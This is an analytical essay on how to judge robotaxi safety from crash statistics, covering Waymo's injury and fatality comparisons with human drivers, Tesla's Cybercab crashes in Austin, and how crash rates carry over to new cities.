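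Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs of police involvement. They found them in 68 percent of the crashes they had marked as reportable and 16 percent of those they had marked as not reportable. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human crashes. Teoh and colleagues largely agree, writing that reading every crash description won't be sustainable as fleets grow.

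Insurance claims provide another check because they depend less on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarizes a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million Waymo miles. Over that distance, Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, rates 88 and 92 percent lower than those for human drivers. Compared with human drivers in recent car models, the rates were 86 and 90 percent lower, so newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage.

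### Objections to the comparison

*Streetsblog USA* calls the human benchmark a "way too low" bar. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep, and a city might reasonably expect a robotaxi to drive as well as a careful, sober person. Nobody can calculate careful drivers' crash rate directly, because the number of miles they drive is unknown. But even if excluding bad drivers halved the human injury rate, Waymo's would still be 64 percent below the halved rate.

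Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. Among those, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent when someone was aboard. Driving empty does lower Waymo's injury rate. But Waymo replies that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82 percent too, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. This shows that empty seats can't account for most of the reduction.

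A low crash rate per mile also doesn't guarantee fewer crashes in a city if robotaxis add traffic. At Waymo's current rates, about 5.6 robotaxi miles produce as many injury crashes as one human-driven mile. A robotaxi trip that replaces a car trip therefore makes the streets safer, even if the robotaxi drives some miles empty, but one that replaces a subway trip adds a small risk.

Perez (2026), in *What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record*, also describes a record that is improving but comes with caveats. But the evidence for fewer injuries on ordinary streets is strong. An early study of 7.1 million miles found an 80 percent reduction, and the figure has stayed about the same over nearly 40 times that distance.

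### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths are too rare for the same confidence. Suppose fatal crashes happen at random at an average rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *N* miles without one is *e*^(−*rN*). To show with 95 percent confidence that a fleet's rate is below *r*, the fleet has to drive far enough without a death that this chance falls to 5 percent:

*e*^(−*rN*) = 0.05, so *rN* ≈ 3 and *N* ≈ 3/*r*

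If a fleet drives n miles without a death, we can be about 95% confident that its death rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Americans have roughly 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet needs to drive 3/(1.2/100 million) = 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at more than 220 million miles in March, so the company would have passed 250 million in the spring.

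However, Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo car, and someone in another vehicle died. The Waymo car didn't cause the crash, but a comparison that ignores fault includes it, just as it includes similar crashes involving human drivers. With one death, the required distance rises to about 395 million miles.

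The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark, because it includes rural highways and counts people killed instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. On the city roads that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Compared with that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would be enough to show that its cars are in fewer fatal crashes per mile if they had been in one, but not if they had been in two. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately.

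Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but a company's own simulation is much weaker evidence than actual driving.

A fleet in a single new city would take far longer to drive enough miles for a useful death rate. If 50 cars each drive 165 miles a day, roughly Waymo's average in California, they cover about 3 million miles a year and would need more than 80 years to reach 250 million. Injury crashes are frequent enough to give a useful rate much sooner. If the fleet had two injury crashes in its first year, its true rate would very probably be below 2.1 per million miles, which is lower than the human benchmark in every area in Waymo's table except Phoenix.

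### Tesla's crashes in Austin

Waymo's crash record can't be used to judge another company's cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the two driverless fleets then operating in San Francisco and found that Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. Both fleets drove in the same city, so a company's system and methods evidently affect its crash rate.

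Tesla's Cybercab was in eight crashes in the two months after its Austin launch, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened in driverless service, at about 5 miles per hour or less. The two that injured someone happened at higher speeds, during tests with a driver aboard, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*.

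Eight crashes mean little without the number of miles driven. Jang's data give Waymo about 5.6 reported crashes of any severity per million miles. Four driverless crashes would match that rate if Cybercabs had driven about 700,000 miles without a human, and they may have driven more. Tesla's whole robotaxi fleet was covering roughly 80,000 miles a day by late October, but the company hasn't published the Cybercab's share. These crashes are less worrying because they happened at low speeds, but they don't show how well the car handles faster roads.

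*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have increased faster than the miles its robotaxis have driven. If so, the crash rate is rising, but that doesn't prove that it exceeds the human rate. The newsletter also counts five cases in which remote staff intervened, which would affect which miles count as driverless. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Tesla could settle much of the argument by publishing its own for each city and vehicle.

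### How an average can hide a bad new domain

Even with good mileage data, a fleet's average can hide a problem in a new city or on a new type of road. Suppose a fleet drives 98 million miles in familiar conditions, with 0.8 crashes per million miles, and 2 million in a new domain, with 4 per million. The total is 78.4 + 8 = 86.4 crashes in 100 million miles, or 0.86 per million. If human drivers average 3 per million, the fleet crashes 71 percent less often than they do overall, but 33 percent more often in the new domain.

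Separate figures would reveal the problem quickly. At the old rate, the new domain would average 1.6 crashes, and the chance of eight or more would be about 1 in 4,000. Eight crashes would be a clear reason to stop expanding and investigate, though they would not prove that the fleet was worse than human drivers, who would average six over the same distance.

Waymo separates its results by area, but only once it has driven enough miles there. In its September 2025 release notes, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of the comparison and the overall average because the city had too few miles. This avoids hiding a new city's results in the average, but it leaves residents without a published comparison during the first months, when they most need one. Waymo could publish the raw miles and crashes from the first day, with a warning that the numbers are small.

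Jang tested how well crash rates carry over between cities. He used 648 crashes that Waymo reported from June 2025 to April 2026, most of them minor:

| City | Crashes | Estimated million miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 |

Phoenix's crash rate alone would have predicted about 105 crashes in San Francisco, but there were 254. Jang tried to predict each city's crashes from those in the other three. A single average rate did badly, and models that allowed for differences between cities did much better.

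Insurers have a standard way to allow for such differences. They combine a city's own rate with the average of all cities, and give its own rate a weight *Z* between 0 and 1 that increases with the amount of data:

estimate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × average rate

For Austin, *Z* is 0.115, so the estimate is 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59 = 6.1 crashes per million miles. This discounts most of Austin's excess above 5.59, which could be due to chance. Even in Phoenix, which has the most miles, *Z* is only 0.455.

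Jang also trained a model to score how similar cities are, based on their roads, population, land use and past crashes. Boston's similarity to San Francisco is 0.87, and Denver's to Austin is 0.76. But using these scores didn't clearly improve the predictions. He estimates that detecting a benefit would take data from about 12 cities, which Waymo's expansion may soon provide.

Before any local driving, the model's 95 percent ranges are 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles for Denver, 0.14 to 8.3 for Boston and 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami. These ranges are too wide to be much use. The middle estimates, between 0.7 and 1.2, also look too low, because every city in the data had a rate of at least 2.9. The forecasts apparently leave out the effect of the main software version, which alone multiplies the predicted rate by about six.

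Jang's mileage estimates also need caution, because he divided the total among cities by their share of all miles through 2025, and Waymo's driving in Austin and Los Angeles has grown quickly since then. Waymo's later figures imply that its cars drove about 10 million miles in Austin in the first half of 2026 alone, more than Jang assigns to the city for all 11 months, so Austin's true rate is probably much lower than 10. The difference between San Francisco and Phoenix is more credible, because Waymo has driven roughly similar distances in both.

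### From Phoenix and San Francisco to the next city

The usual argument that robotaxis should be about as safe in a new city as in Phoenix and San Francisco has three premises: the cars run the same software that drove safely in those two cities, most conditions in the new city also occur in those two, and testing will find the remaining differences before they hurt anyone.

The claim about the software is largely true, since Waymo sends its main releases to the whole fleet. But the software keeps changing, and much of the record comes from older versions. The release that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses arrived after the fleet had driven tens of millions of miles. Cars that share software also share its flaws. The same program can also perform differently in different places. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) notes that software trained to imitate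 human driving in one city can have a higher risk of collision in another, where road geometry, traffic rules and people's behavior differ.

Waymo's newer cities provide a rough test of whether conditions are similar enough for a crash record to carry over. In Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles combined, its cars have about 0.68 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would have had about 14 in Austin and six in Atlanta. They had about 11 in Austin and seven in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about 68 and 56 over the same distances. Waymo's injury crash record therefore carried over well to both cities, though minor crashes seem to vary more from place to place.

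But Austin and Atlanta, like the three older cities, get little snow. Jang's similarity scores don't include snow either, so Boston can score close to San Francisco even though it gets much more snow. The evidence that crash records carry over is good for a city such as Tampa on an ordinary day, when conditions overlap, but weak for Denver in a snowstorm. It also doesn't cover freeways in any city.

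The claim that testing finds the remaining differences has the least support. Testing surely finds many faults that the public never hears about, but it evidently missed dangerous ones involving the flood in San Antonio and the closed freeway ramps in Phoenix, where Waymo has operated longest.

Waymo argues more carefully that good results in existing cities build confidence in its process for deciding when a system is ready, and that this process should produce similar results elsewhere. This is better than relying on the crash record alone, because Waymo can adapt the process to snow or unfamiliar traffic laws. But it also depends more on the quality of Waymo's testing, which outsiders can see less of than the crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations.

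### Harm without a crash

Waymo's comparison leaves out blocked ambulances and crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, for example by making another driver swerve. Leaving out these crashes is fair to Waymo because police data also leave out human-driven cars that weren't touched. But robotaxis may stop in unusual places more often than human drivers do, so the comparison could miss more harm from robotaxis than from human drivers.

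Crash statistics also leave out near misses in work zones. Waymo's two freeway recalls list 24 cases in 2026 of its cars entering closed ramps or lanes. If one in 20 such entries seriously injured a worker (an invented rate), the expected number of injuries would be about one. The crash comparison excludes freeways, so that injury would not change the 95 percent reduction. Even if it were added to Waymo's three serious crashes, the reduction would fall only to 93 percent. California's regulators could therefore accept Waymo's crash statistics and still consider its freeway driving an imminent hazard.

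Cities need separate measures for these harms, such as how many times cars enter closed lanes per thousand closures they pass, and how many minutes they block traffic per thousand miles. California could also require Waymo to count its cars' long stops in each city on ordinary days, as Waymo did for the San Francisco power cut.
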